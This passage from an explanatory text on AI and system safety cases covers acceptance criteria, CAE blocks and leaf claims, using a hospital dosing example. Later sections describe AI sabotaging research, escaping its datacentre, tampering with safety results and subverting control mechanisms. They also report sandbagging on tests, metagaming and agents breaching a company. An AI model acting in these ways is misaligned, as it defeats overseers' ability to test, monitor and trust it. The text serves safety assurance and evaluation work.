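They may still disagree about what the tier means for risk, since the same capability can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's chapter on these commitments, applies to providers of models and doesn't cover AI systems as such. Its principles include taking context into account, but a provider can't foresee everything customers will build.

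Google DeepMind's scheming case, which the RobotCorp team reviewed, shows how the link between capability and harm can fail. Google DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation. If tests show that a model lacks either one, it should not pose this risk. Barrett and colleagues object that a model might cause harm by strategies that no human would use, so human-level stealth may be the wrong threshold. They also find "basic situational awareness" too loosely defined for a reviewer to know which test result would refute it.

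The hospital could make the same mistake by accepting any model that scores at least 95% on a pharmacology exam. Everyone would agree on whether a model had passed, but the exam might have no questions about patients with failing kidneys, and it wouldn't test whether the pharmacist catches the model's mistakes. A capability threshold needs its own argument that staying below it, or above it in this case, keeps the risk acceptable.

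### Several criteria at once

Any single criterion leaves something out, so developers often use several. The simplest rule is that the system must meet all of them. CSET describes the EU's Code as working this way, since providers are supposed to proceed with a release only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. The advantage is that a very good result on one risk can't compensate for a bad result on another.

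This rule has two drawbacks. Many small risks can each pass and still add up to a large one, unless somebody sets a limit on the total. Because any failure blocks the release, the people who set the limits may also be tempted to make them easy to meet.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most detailed set of acceptance criteria for automated driving. *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (Waymo, 2023) sets out "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top-level goal of the company's safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to judge whether a new release meets this goal.

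| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the causes of hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks for each requirement, and how risky any failures are |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the system avoids collisions when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a reference driver |
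| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or slows down |
| Rules of the road | How well the system follows traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | How the system performs in situations where serious injury is likely |
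| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks above "very low" in time |
| Field safety | Whether staff find new risks in cars already on the road and act on them |

This list includes several kinds of criteria. The criterion for predicted collision risk is a comparison with human drivers, while the one for impeded progress uses target rates. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have completed their analyses. These matter because a flawless test result means less if nobody looked for the hazards the test should have covered. However, a company could complete every analysis and still build a dangerous car, because these criteria don't measure safety.

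The list alone doesn't let an outsider decide whether a Waymo release is acceptably safe, because Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out the targets, such as how many collisions per million miles are acceptable. They argue that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after they agree on which measures to use. That order is reasonable for an industry standard, but until the benchmarks are set, two outside reviewers with all of Waymo's test data could reach different verdicts.

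Waymo also does not require a release to pass all twelve criteria mechanically. It combines the results in a qualitative judgement, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can block a deployment, and this has happened, but according to the paper, one failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable. Waymo can also approve a release for fewer miles, for certain cities or for a gradual rollout, which reduces the risk while staff watch how the cars perform.

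The flexibility is useful because nobody yet knows how to combine a cybersecurity weakness and a collision rate into one number. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Waymo's earlier safety case paper, experts similarly hold that no single number can express the safety of such complex systems. But qualitative judgement brings back some of the disagreement that acceptance criteria should remove. Waymo could reduce this disagreement by publishing its targets and explaining why it approved any release that missed one.

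### Who may set the number

A test can show whether a system meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, but not whether that limit is right. The right limit depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the benefits. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* calls acceptance criteria "stakeholder-dependent", and different stakeholders may well want different limits. For example, a hospital manager might accept a risk that a patient wouldn't.

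At Waymo, the people responsible for each method recommend targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Everyone involved works for Waymo. Under the EU's Code, AI providers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as CSET points out, although they must notify the EU's AI Office of their risk management framework.

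Developers know their systems best, and for a new technology they may be the only ones who can propose a sensible figure. But they gain from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk also depends on public consensus about what is acceptable, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, and no company can create that consensus on its own.

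Setting the number early removes part of the conflict of interest. Waymo fixes or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. CSET considers advance definition critical in the EU's Code too, because it prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance when a release decision is near. A provider can still choose a generous limit at the start, so someone who doesn't profit from the release has to approve the number or at least be able to reject it.

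A hospital can arrange this more easily than most AI companies can. The supplier can tell the safety committee what the software is likely to achieve, but shouldn't have a vote. The committee could include pharmacists, doctors and a patient representative, and should publish its reasons along with the limit. The medical director then approves the criterion before seeing any trial results.

### The criterion for the dose example

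The committee's acceptance criterion is an absolute limit of 1 harmful wrong dose given per 100,000 proposed, which it derives by comparison with current practice. Suppose the hospital's records show about 2 per 100,000 when doctors work out the doses themselves. The committee thinks new software should be clearly better than that to be worth the disruption, so it halves the figure.

The records probably miss some errors, because staff don't report everything. If so, the true baseline is higher than 2 and the limit is stricter than the committee intended. The committee accepts the stricter limit but documents the underreporting. Otherwise somebody might later compare a closely monitored trial of the software with the incomplete records and conclude that the software made things worse.

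Each part of the criterion needs a definition if two reviewers are to count the same events.

| Words in the criterion | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "harmful" | The patient needs extra treatment or a longer stay, suffers lasting injury or dies because of the dose |
| "wrong dose" | A dose outside the range in the hospital's dosing guide for that patient, whether too high or too low |
| "given" | The patient received it, so an overdose that the pharmacist stops doesn't count |
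| "per 100,000 proposed" | The average over all proposals on the adult wards, including those the pharmacist rejects |

The word "given" follows from the context of the top-level claim, which includes the pharmacist's check in the system. The committee includes doses that are too low because reviewers might otherwise overlook a patient who has a stroke after getting too little blood thinner.

The criterion is an average, so a system could meet it even if all the patients it harmed were in one group, such as those with kidney disease. The committee could add a separate limit for these patients, but it would need to derive that limit too, and the hospital's records may include too few of them to give a useful baseline. The committee decides to keep one criterion for now and to ask that the argument supporting the claim cover high-risk groups explicitly.

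Issue 1 of the acceptance criteria also requires 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. By the formula from the braking example, showing this directly would take about 300,000 proposals without a single harmful wrong dose. The hospital can't do this before the software goes into use, because no patient has yet received a dose that the software proposed. It therefore needs validation targets that it can check in advance. One target could limit how often the software proposes a dangerous dose when given the records of past patients. Another could set how often pharmacists must stop such a dose in a trial with imaginary patients. If these results turn out to be poor predictors of errors on the wards, the hospital has to change its targets, but the committee's limit of 1 in 100,000 stays the same.

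## Breaking the top-level claim down into subclaims

The hospital can't directly test its limit of 1 harmful wrong dose per 100,000 proposals before using the software, so the safety case has to support the limit with testable claims and show that those claims are enough.

In some early assurance cases, placing one claim under another meant only that the case for the upper claim included a section on the lower one. A reader couldn't tell whether the lower claims were supposed to prove the upper one or were only related to it. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived five standard steps, called CAE Blocks: concretion, substitution, decomposition, calculation and evidence incorporation. Bloomfield and Rushby later built Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE, on these five steps alone.

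Most blocks need a side-claim, which justifies the step itself. Suppose an author supports a claim C with two subclaims, P₁ and P₂, and S is the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write such a step as

S → (P₁ and P₂ → C)

and point out that it is logically equivalent to

(S and P₁ and P₂) → C

If the side-claim S is false, the step does not establish C, however good the evidence for the subclaims P₁ and P₂. Authors write S separately from the subclaims because it usually concerns something different, such as whether a list is complete, and so that reviewers know where to find it.

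### Making the claim definite

Concretion gives part of a claim a more precise definition, and it usually comes near the top of a case. The hospital's author uses it to replace "acceptably safe" in the top-level claim with the committee's limit on harmful wrong doses. The committee's published reasons for the limit support the side-claim that a system within this limit is acceptably safe.

Concretion fails when the precise claim leaves out something that the vague one covered. Suppose the software crashes one evening and a patient with a serious infection gets an antibiotic four hours late. The dose is correct, so the delay doesn't count against the limit on wrong doses, but few people would call this safe. A reviewer who notices this should challenge the side-claim, because more evidence about wrong doses wouldn't help.

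### Splitting the dose limit into two rates

A calculation block derives a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims. In the hospital, the system causes a harmful wrong dose when the software proposes one and the pharmacist misses it. The author therefore writes two subclaims:

- At most 1 in 1,000 of the software's proposals would harm the patient if given.
- The pharmacist misses at most 1 in 100 of these harmful proposals.

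Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000, which is the committee's limit.

Testing the two subclaims separately takes far fewer proposals than the 300,000 that a direct test would need. By the same formula, 95% confidence in the software's rate takes about 3,000 proposals with none harmful, and 95% confidence in the pharmacist's rate takes about 300 harmful proposals, all caught. The hospital can run both tests before any patient is at risk, although 95% confidence in each rate doesn't guarantee 95% confidence in the two rates multiplied together.

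The step depends on the side-claim that *the pharmacist's miss rate holds for the errors the system actually makes*. Suppose the hospital measures the rate by planting errors among proposals for imaginary patients. Pharmacists miss 1 in 200 of the tenfold overdoses, which are easy to spot, but 1 in 10 of the doses that are too high only because the patient's kidneys are failing. If 95% of the planted errors are tenfold overdoses, the average miss rate is just under 1 in 100, and the test supports the subclaim. But if half of the software's real errors involve failing kidneys, pharmacists miss about 1 in 19 of its errors overall. About 5 harmful doses per 100,000 proposals would then reach patients, even though the hospital ran the test correctly.

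The side-claim can also fail if the same thing misleads both the software and the pharmacist. An out-of-date kidney result in the patient's record could make the software propose too high a dose and make that dose look fine to the pharmacist. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly advise engineers working on self-driving vehicles with several layers of protection not to assume that the layers fail independently and, where possible, to use experimental data on how failures correlate. A pharmacist who sees a planted error every few minutes is also likely to check more carefully than one who has approved 900 good proposals in a row.

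The two rates use up the whole limit, so the author also has to rule out other ways for the system to cause a harmful wrong dose. For example, a pharmacist might try to correct a safe proposal and make it dangerous. The hospital could prevent this by letting pharmacists accept or reject proposals but not edit them.

### Dividing a claim into parts

Decomposition splits a claim into subclaims, one for each item in a list of, for example, components, hazards or periods of time. The safety committee asked the author to cover high-risk patients explicitly, so the author splits the claim about harmful proposals by patient group. One subclaim applies the limit of 1 in 1,000 to patients with kidney disease, and the other applies it to everyone else. Together, the subclaims are stricter than the parent claim, which limits only the average across all patients.

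Here the side-claim is that the two groups include every adult patient, which is true by definition. Most lists of subclaims are harder to complete. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, where a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The claim that Tim is a safe driver is divided into four subclaims: he meets the legal requirements, he hasn't had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is making him drive worse than usual. This list is incomplete, because all four could be true of somebody who passed his driving test last week.

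To judge whether the four subclaims are enough, the father would need to know something about how young men drive. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting such knowledge in a separate document, which they call a theory, and having experts write and review it. The case then needs side-claims that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim. This keeps accident statistics out of the argument, and other people can reuse the theory.

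Even a complete list may not be enough, because the parts can interact. Suppose the author splits a claim about overdoses into one subclaim for each medicine and shows that the software never exceeds the maximum dose of any of them. The software could still propose paracetamol tablets together with a combined painkiller that contains paracetamol. Each dose would be acceptable on its own, but together they could damage the patient's liver. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the side-claim for a list of hazards to cover combinations as well as individual hazards.

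### Moving to claims that evidence can support

Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent for the purpose. In the hospital's case, a claim about the doses the software proposes from past patients' records replaces a claim about the doses it proposes on the wards. The side-claim is that those records resemble the data the software will receive on the wards in every way that affects its errors. This could be false because past records are complete, whereas on a ward the software may have to propose a dose before the patient's blood results arrive.

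Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence. For example, it connects the claim that the software made no harmful proposals on 3,000 past records to the test report. The author has to justify that the report concerns the right system and that the testers could recognise a harmful proposal. In an example from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers rely on a test oracle (the means of judging whether each test result is correct) that they validated on the previous version of the system. Some requirements have changed since then, so the validation does not show that the oracle judges those requirements correctly. The hospital would make the same mistake if it marked the software's proposals against last year's dosing guide.

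This step should establish only what somebody measured, and a separate substitution should argue for what the measurement means.

### GSN strategies and Kelly's six steps

GSN authors can write any strategy they like, such as "Argument over all identified hazards", but they have to work out for themselves what each strategy needs to be sound.

Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN, gives authors a method with six steps:

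1. Identify the goal to support.
2. State the basis for the goal, such as its context.
3. Choose a strategy.
4. State the basis for the strategy, such as its assumptions.
5. Carry out the strategy by writing subgoals, and return to step 1 for each.
6. When a goal needs no further breakdown, identify the evidence for it.

Kelly's method gives authors an ordered list of questions to answer, and CAE Blocks limit the possible answers. An author could use both by choosing a block in step 3 and writing its side-claim in step 4.

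The practical difference is mostly in step 4. In the SCSC working group's example about eliminated hazards, the author assumes that the hazard analysis missed no credible hazard. With CAE Blocks, the same statement would normally be a side-claim with its own evidence, such as a record showing that a competent team followed an accepted method. In Assurance 2.0, authors support such a claim by default, but they can instead mark it as an assumption and stop there.

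### Why Assurance 2.0 asks for deductive steps

Rushby's proposal to confine doubt to the leaves became a central rule of Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Where the subclaims alone don't guarantee the parent claim, the author has to add a side-claim so that together they do. Any doubt is then about whether a particular subclaim or side-claim is true, and the author has to support each with evidence.

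Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives two reasons for making the step from subclaims to parent claim deductive. One is that most assurance cases are too large to understand all at once, so reviewers need to check them one step at a time, and for a deductive step they only have to check whether the subclaims guarantee the parent. The other is that an author who calls a step inductive admits a gap. If the gap is insignificant, the author could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case deals with it, the reviewer has to find that part.

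His other reason is that nobody can estimate the size of the gap. Any reasonable inductive step would become deductive if the author added some missing claim. If the author knows anything about that claim, they should add it; otherwise, they can't say how much doubt it causes.

The second argument seems too strong. A hospital might not know what its latest hazard analysis missed, but still know that its analyses missed a serious hazard in 2 of the last 20 projects, which helps it estimate the size of the gap. However, the deductive form is still helpful here. The author can attach this record to the side-claim "The hazard analysis found every serious hazard", and reviewers would then see that the evidence for the claim is poor.

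One objection to deductive arguments is that people who reason about safety rarely have proofs. They generalise from tests and past experience, and they can't prove that a list of hazards is complete. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticise forcing everyday arguments into the form of a proof, and Bloomfield and Rushby have adopted it "with pride". They reply that they apply it only to assurance cases, which should leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. They also accept premises that are plausible rather than certain, so the conclusion that the dose software is safe would also be only plausible.

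Rushby answers the objection that strictly deductive steps are very hard to write by saying that assurance itself is hard, and inductive steps only make it look easier. Writers can make the deductive steps more manageable by choosing good intermediate claims, much as mathematicians choose lemmas. But he speculates that the approach suits claims about software correctness better than claims about system safety, and says that experiments are needed. This reservation matters for the hospital and for most AI developers because their top-level claims are about safety.

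An author can also satisfy the rule trivially, because adding the side-claim "These subclaims are enough" makes any step deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby deliberately do something similar in unfinished cases, adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence as a reminder. In a finished case, asserting without evidence that the subclaims are enough would hide the gap by making the diagram look complete. Side-claims are also easy to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their outline case for a self-driving vehicle to keep it short, although they say a real case would need them.

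The deductive standard therefore works only if reviewers examine side-claims as critically as test results. When an author can't find a convincing side-claim, it is better to say so. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) advise flagging the step as inductive and treating it with special care.

### Choosing what to split by

The blocks don't determine whether an author should divide a claim by hazard, by component or in some other way. The hospital has at least four options.

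| Split by | Possible subclaims in the dose case | What the side-claim has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The risks from overdoses and from underdoses are acceptable | The list includes every hazard, and the total risk is acceptable |
| Component | The software rarely proposes a harmful dose, and the pharmacist rarely misses one | The pharmacist's miss rate holds for the software's real errors |
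| Life-cycle stage | The system is safe when the hospital introduces it, and it stays safe afterwards | The stages cover the whole period of use |
| Causal pathway | Harm is unlikely to result from a wrong patient record, a model error or a misread screen | Other pathways add little risk |

Splitting by hazard works well when engineers have an established way of finding hazards. The author can then support the side-claim by showing that a competent team applied the method diligently. For a new kind of AI system, the method may have no track record, in which case the same evidence would be much less convincing.

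Splitting by component lets different teams collect evidence separately and lets the case's author rely more on parts that are easier to check. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues consider adding a simple safety monitor to a vehicle that depends on machine learning. The monitor detects when the vehicle is close to an unsafe condition and triggers a recovery, so engineers don't need to trust the learned parts as much. Bloomfield and colleagues split their case first by component, then by properties such as timing and reliability.

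Splitting a claim by life-cycle stage is useful when the evidence becomes available at different times. Bloomfield and colleagues separate the claim that a component behaves as required when deployed from the claim that it will continue to do so. Tests before deployment can support the first claim but provide little evidence for the second if the software or its surroundings change.

Causal pathways describe how an accident might happen, which makes it easier for experts to say where the description is wrong. However, several pathways may need the same evidence.

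An author can use different splits at different levels, as the hospital does when it splits by component and then by patient group. At each level, it makes sense to ask which split's side-claim the author could support, because neat subclaims aren't much use if nobody can show that they are enough to establish the claim above them.

### A case that follows training into use

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) organises its case mainly by stage. It considers a hypothetical AI agent that is slightly better than people at research and works inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. People may not be able to judge its answers directly, so the company trains it through debates in which two AI systems argue and a simulated human judge picks the winner.

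Four key claims support the conclusion that the agent won't cause unacceptable outcomes:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, continued training keeps the error rate from rising past a somewhat higher limit, ε.
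4. The agent can't cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of ε.

Each claim builds on the one before it. The third uses the error rate from the second, and the fourth uses the limit from the third. The company could replace debate with another training method and keep the fourth claim if the new method achieved the same error rate. But the case depends on all four claims, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a failure in another.

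The company can't check the second claim directly, because it has no direct way to tell whether the agent's answers are true. Buhl and colleagues instead compare them with the answers from an imaginary debate, too large to run in practice, that explores every possible argument and counterargument. The safety case's author would have to show that the agent gives nearly the same answers as this debate would, and that the debate's answers are mostly true.

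For the fourth claim, they assume the worst case, in which every error is a deliberate step towards harm. They divide the possible harm into false research, malicious code in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from its datacentre. The side-claim that this list is complete has unusually good support, because the datacentre has no outside connection. Any harm has to come from what leaves it, which must be a research paper, something hidden in the output, or the agent itself. This reasoning depends on the datacentre staying isolated.

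The sketch develops only the branch about false research. Its author would need to show that sabotage takes some number of bad actions, *Z*, and that the agent can't take that many in one run. In an invented example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions per run at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 10 errors, well below the 100 bad actions needed for sabotage. That margin disappears if errors from many runs can add up to a single plan. The company resets the datacentre after each run to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset.

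They also label some steps "deductive" when the subclaims don't strictly imply the parent claim but could be reworded to do so. This is convenient in a sketch, but a reader can't tell whether such a step only needs more careful wording or is missing a real reason.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. In particular, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't avoiding certain strategies during training so that they won't be reinforced. The breakdown is still useful because it divides the broad question of whether the agent is trustworthy into separate research problems. Where Buhl and colleagues don't yet know what evidence could support a claim, they leave its evidence box blank.

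### A case that argues each pathway separately

Anthropic had to choose how to split the top-level claim for a model that people were already using. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's report on the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Bowman prefers the term "risk report" because AI safety doesn't yet have the rigorous methods that "safety case" suggests.

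The team first planned three largely independent arguments. One would show that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, another that it wouldn't attempt it, and the third that Anthropic would notice and stop any attempt in time. This split is attractive because the conclusion could survive the failure of any two arguments.

None of the three arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do a fair amount of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that it had no hidden harmful intentions, but the team couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in the context changed its behaviour. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the monitoring infrastructure that the third argument required.

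The team instead listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, each built around a critical action by the model, such as tampering with the results of safety research. It then collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company's safeguards. For each pathway, the team wrote a couple of pages on how these claims combine to show that the risk is low. A safeguard can therefore support the argument for some pathways even if it doesn't stop every kind of sabotage.

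The weak point is the side-claim that ruling out these nine pathways rules out the risk of sabotage more broadly. The team refined the list until it felt reasonably confident of this. Since the nine are only representative, the author also needs a reason to believe that the same safeguards would stop unlisted pathways. An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, while disagreeing on some details. Their agreement is some evidence for the side-claim, but reviewers who start from a list may find it harder to think of pathways that aren't on it.

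The nine arguments can also fail together. While collecting information, the team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, and it mattered for two or three of the pathways. Anthropic has since committed to similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier, and an author of such a report could state a shared claim about permissions once and link it to every pathway that depends on it. If the claim turned out to be false, reviewers could then see which arguments no longer held.

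## Writing leaf claims that evidence can confirm or refute

An author can stop breaking down a claim once they can say, before seeing any results, which result would confirm it and which would refute it. Having some evidence isn't enough. The hospital's author could attach a 200-page test report to the claim "The software handles patients with kidney disease well", but nobody could say what results would refute it.

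The author has to decide what "well" means in advance because people can make almost any result look like a success afterwards. Suppose the software proposes harmful doses for 4 of 3,000 kidney patients. That is above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the case needs for this group, but if nobody has written the limit down, the supplier can point out that more than 99.8% of the doses were harmless.

### A checklist for the wording

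A leaf claim usually meets this rule if its wording, together with its context, settles six things: the object and its version, the property, the conditions, the measure, the threshold and the period. The claim about kidney patients settles almost none of them. A better version would be:

"Given the records of the 3,000 adults with kidney disease in test set 2, all admitted in 2025, release 4.2 with model 7 proposes no dose that either of two pharmacists marks as harmful."

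| Item | "The software handles patients with kidney disease well" | The better version |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | "The software", in any release | Release 4.2 with model 7 |
| Property | Handling patients "well" | Not proposing harmful doses |
| Conditions | Any patient with kidney disease, with any kind of record | The 3,000 records in test set 2 |
| Measure | None | The number of doses that at least one of the two pharmacists marks as harmful |
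| Threshold | None | Zero |
| Period | None | Admissions in 2025 |

The measure includes a rule for disagreements between the pharmacists. Without one, the author could decide whose opinion counts after seeing the results. The period matters even for a test on old records, because a medicine the hospital introduced in 2026 won't appear in them.

The better version is true unless the pharmacists mark a dose as harmful. The author should also plan for a test that goes wrong. If the software crashes on 200 of the records, the supplier might want to leave those patients out, but they may be the most complicated ones. The test plan could count each crash as a failure or require a new test.

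A claim can pass the whole checklist and still be useless. "Release 4.2 with model 7 started within five seconds in all 50 attempts on the ward computers on 3 March 2026" is easy to confirm or refute, but it gives no information about kidney patients. The author also has to explain why a result matters.

### What the evidence shows and what it means

Assurance 2.0 puts two claims at the bottom of a branch. The lower one, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the measured claim, states what the evidence shows. The one above it, the useful claim, states what this means for the system. A substitution leads from the measured claim to the useful one.

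In the hospital's case, the measured claim is about the 3,000 records. The useful claim is that at most 1 in 1,000 proposals for kidney patients on the wards would cause harm if given. Only the measured claim is a leaf. If the pharmacists mark one dose as harmful, the measured claim is false, but the useful claim may still be true, since 1 in 3,000 is well below the limit. The author can no longer use the measured claim to support the useful one, and needs to find other evidence or fix the software.

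Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the two levels with test coverage, a record of how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. One demanding kind, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software halves a dose if the patient is over 75 and has poor kidney function. Three test patients are enough: an 80-year-old with poor kidney function, a 60-year-old with poor kidney function, and an 80-year-old with healthy kidneys.

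In one example, the measured claim is that testing achieved MC/DC coverage and found no faults. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, meaning code that no input could trigger. The measured claim supports the useful one because the tests reached all of the code.

Test coverage gives much less support to the claim that the software does everything it should. If the developers forgot to write a rule for dialysis patients, there is no code for the tests to miss, and coverage can still be complete. Coverage also provides little evidence about a learned model, because almost any patient record exercises all the code that runs the model, while the proposed dose depends on numbers the model learned in training.

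Static analysis, in which a tool checks code without running it, has a similar gap. The measured claim might be "The analyser reported no possible division by zero in release 4.2", and the useful claim "Release 4.2 never divides by zero". The second follows from the first only if the analyser covered all the code and reports every possible division by zero. Some tools leave out doubtful cases to reduce false alarms. Keeping the two claims separate lets the author use the side-claim of the substitution to justify relying on the tool.

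AI developers often have to infer from tests how a model will behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company uses tests as proxies. In one study, OpenAI's researchers compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. The models they studied often engage in "metagaming", which includes reasoning about what a test is looking for. To the researchers' surprise, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

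However, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The test results therefore seem to be decent evidence for the useful claim that one model respects warnings more often than another, but weaker evidence for a claim about how often either model ignores warnings in real use.

### Choosing evidence to fit the claim

In Hawkins and Kelly's method, the safety case author first writes the claim, then asks which kinds of evidence could support it and what limitations each kind has. If a limitation matters for the claim, the author looks for other evidence that doesn't share it.

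Tests alone can't confirm the claim that the software never proposes more than the hospital's maximum dose of any medicine on the March 2026 list, because they may not trigger every output. But if a few lines of ordinary code cap every dose, an engineer can inspect those lines and show that the cap works for all inputs. A few tests can then check that the supplier installed the cap in release 4.2.

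For the claim about harmful doses for kidney patients, tests on patient records are much better evidence than inspection. Inspection wouldn't help because nobody can read a learned model and work out which doses it will propose.

Another way to choose evidence is to ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. Rushby wants evidence to discriminate between a claim C and its negation ¬C. One measure he discusses for a piece of evidence E is

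[P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way, and 1 if it could only occur when the claim is true.

In his example, a correct system passes its tests about 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one about 33% of the time, which gives a score of 0.49. The incorrect system passes so often partly because the test oracle is poor, in part because engineers derive it from a specification that may be wrong. If engineers start testing only after confirming that the specification is testable, an incorrect system passes about 13% of the time and the score rises to 0.76.

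Rushby says he made these probabilities up. He thinks such calculations are mainly useful for helping people choose evidence, and this one suggests that an author with weak test evidence doesn't always need more tests. At the hospital, checking the pharmacists' marking guide might strengthen the claim about kidney patients more than adding another 1,000 records would.

### From a cyber risk to a test score

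*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how an author can get from a very broad risk to a leaf claim. The template is for an inability argument, an argument that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. Here the harm is cyberattacks, and the upper claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The author gets from this claim to a test result in four steps:

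1. Describe specific risks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are tasks that evaluators can safely test and that should predict the dangerous ability. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. A computer can grade them because the solver either finds the text or doesn't.
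3. Set a threshold, which here is the score of an apprentice working without the model.
4. Choose how to run the test, for example with the model working alone or with people using it, and record the score.

The resulting leaf claim is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the tasks about finding weaknesses. A developer using the template still has to add the model version, the tools the model had during the test, and the date.

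The threshold is the hardest part to fill in. Evaluators can turn "apprentice" into a number only if they know how apprentices would score with nothing but internet search. They could run an experiment to find out, but Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers in a study may not share the motivation or constraints of real attackers. Experts can estimate the score instead, but then the threshold depends on their opinion, even though it looks exact.

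Each step also needs a side-claim. For example, the proxy tasks have to resemble the real work closely enough that if the model fails them, the risk is of no concern. One defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Another is that skills can interact, so separate scores may not reflect what the model could do in a real attack. They suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks, which would help mainly with the first problem.

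Models in 2026 are too capable for this argument. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the summer. A developer whose agents have broken into a real company can't credibly argue that its models are unable to carry out cyberattacks. It has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent harm or that its models reliably refrain from causing it.

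The breach doesn't refute the template's leaf claim, because Hugging Face isn't critical national infrastructure and the claim is about helping a non-expert. The template's risks all involve a human attacker. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered AI systems that attack on their own "speculative" and left them for later research. So the breach could have happened even if every leaf claim in such a case were true. In practice, though, agents capable of such a breach would probably also beat an apprentice's score.

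They also thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Ten months later, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found evidence of it. Its *Scheming research* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it was in 2024, unless the evaluators can also show that the model was trying.

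### The four claims Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI

In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, the training and safeguards meant to keep models doing what their developers intend. Apollo's earlier *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that outside evaluators should try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which makes the wording of those claims important.

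The table gives OpenAI's wording of the four claims, as the blogger thezvi quotes it. The definitions in the last column are suggestions, not part of the agreement.

| Claim | What it lacks as a leaf claim | Definitions that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| "Training did not incentivize subversion" | Which training runs it covers and what counts as an incentive | Named runs, and a rule such as "attempts at subversion earned more reward on average than other attempts at the same task" |
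| "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" | What makes an evaluation "strong" and how hard the testers tried | A fixed set of tests, a minimum amount of testing, and the number of attempts at subversion that would refute the claim |
| "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" | Which models, dates and records it covers, and how an attempt differs from a mistake | Named models and dates, the share of sessions that reviewers examine, and rules for classifying what they find |
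| "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" | Who or what would detect it, from which records and how often | A named monitor, a set of labelled examples, a minimum detection rate and a maximum rate of false alarms |

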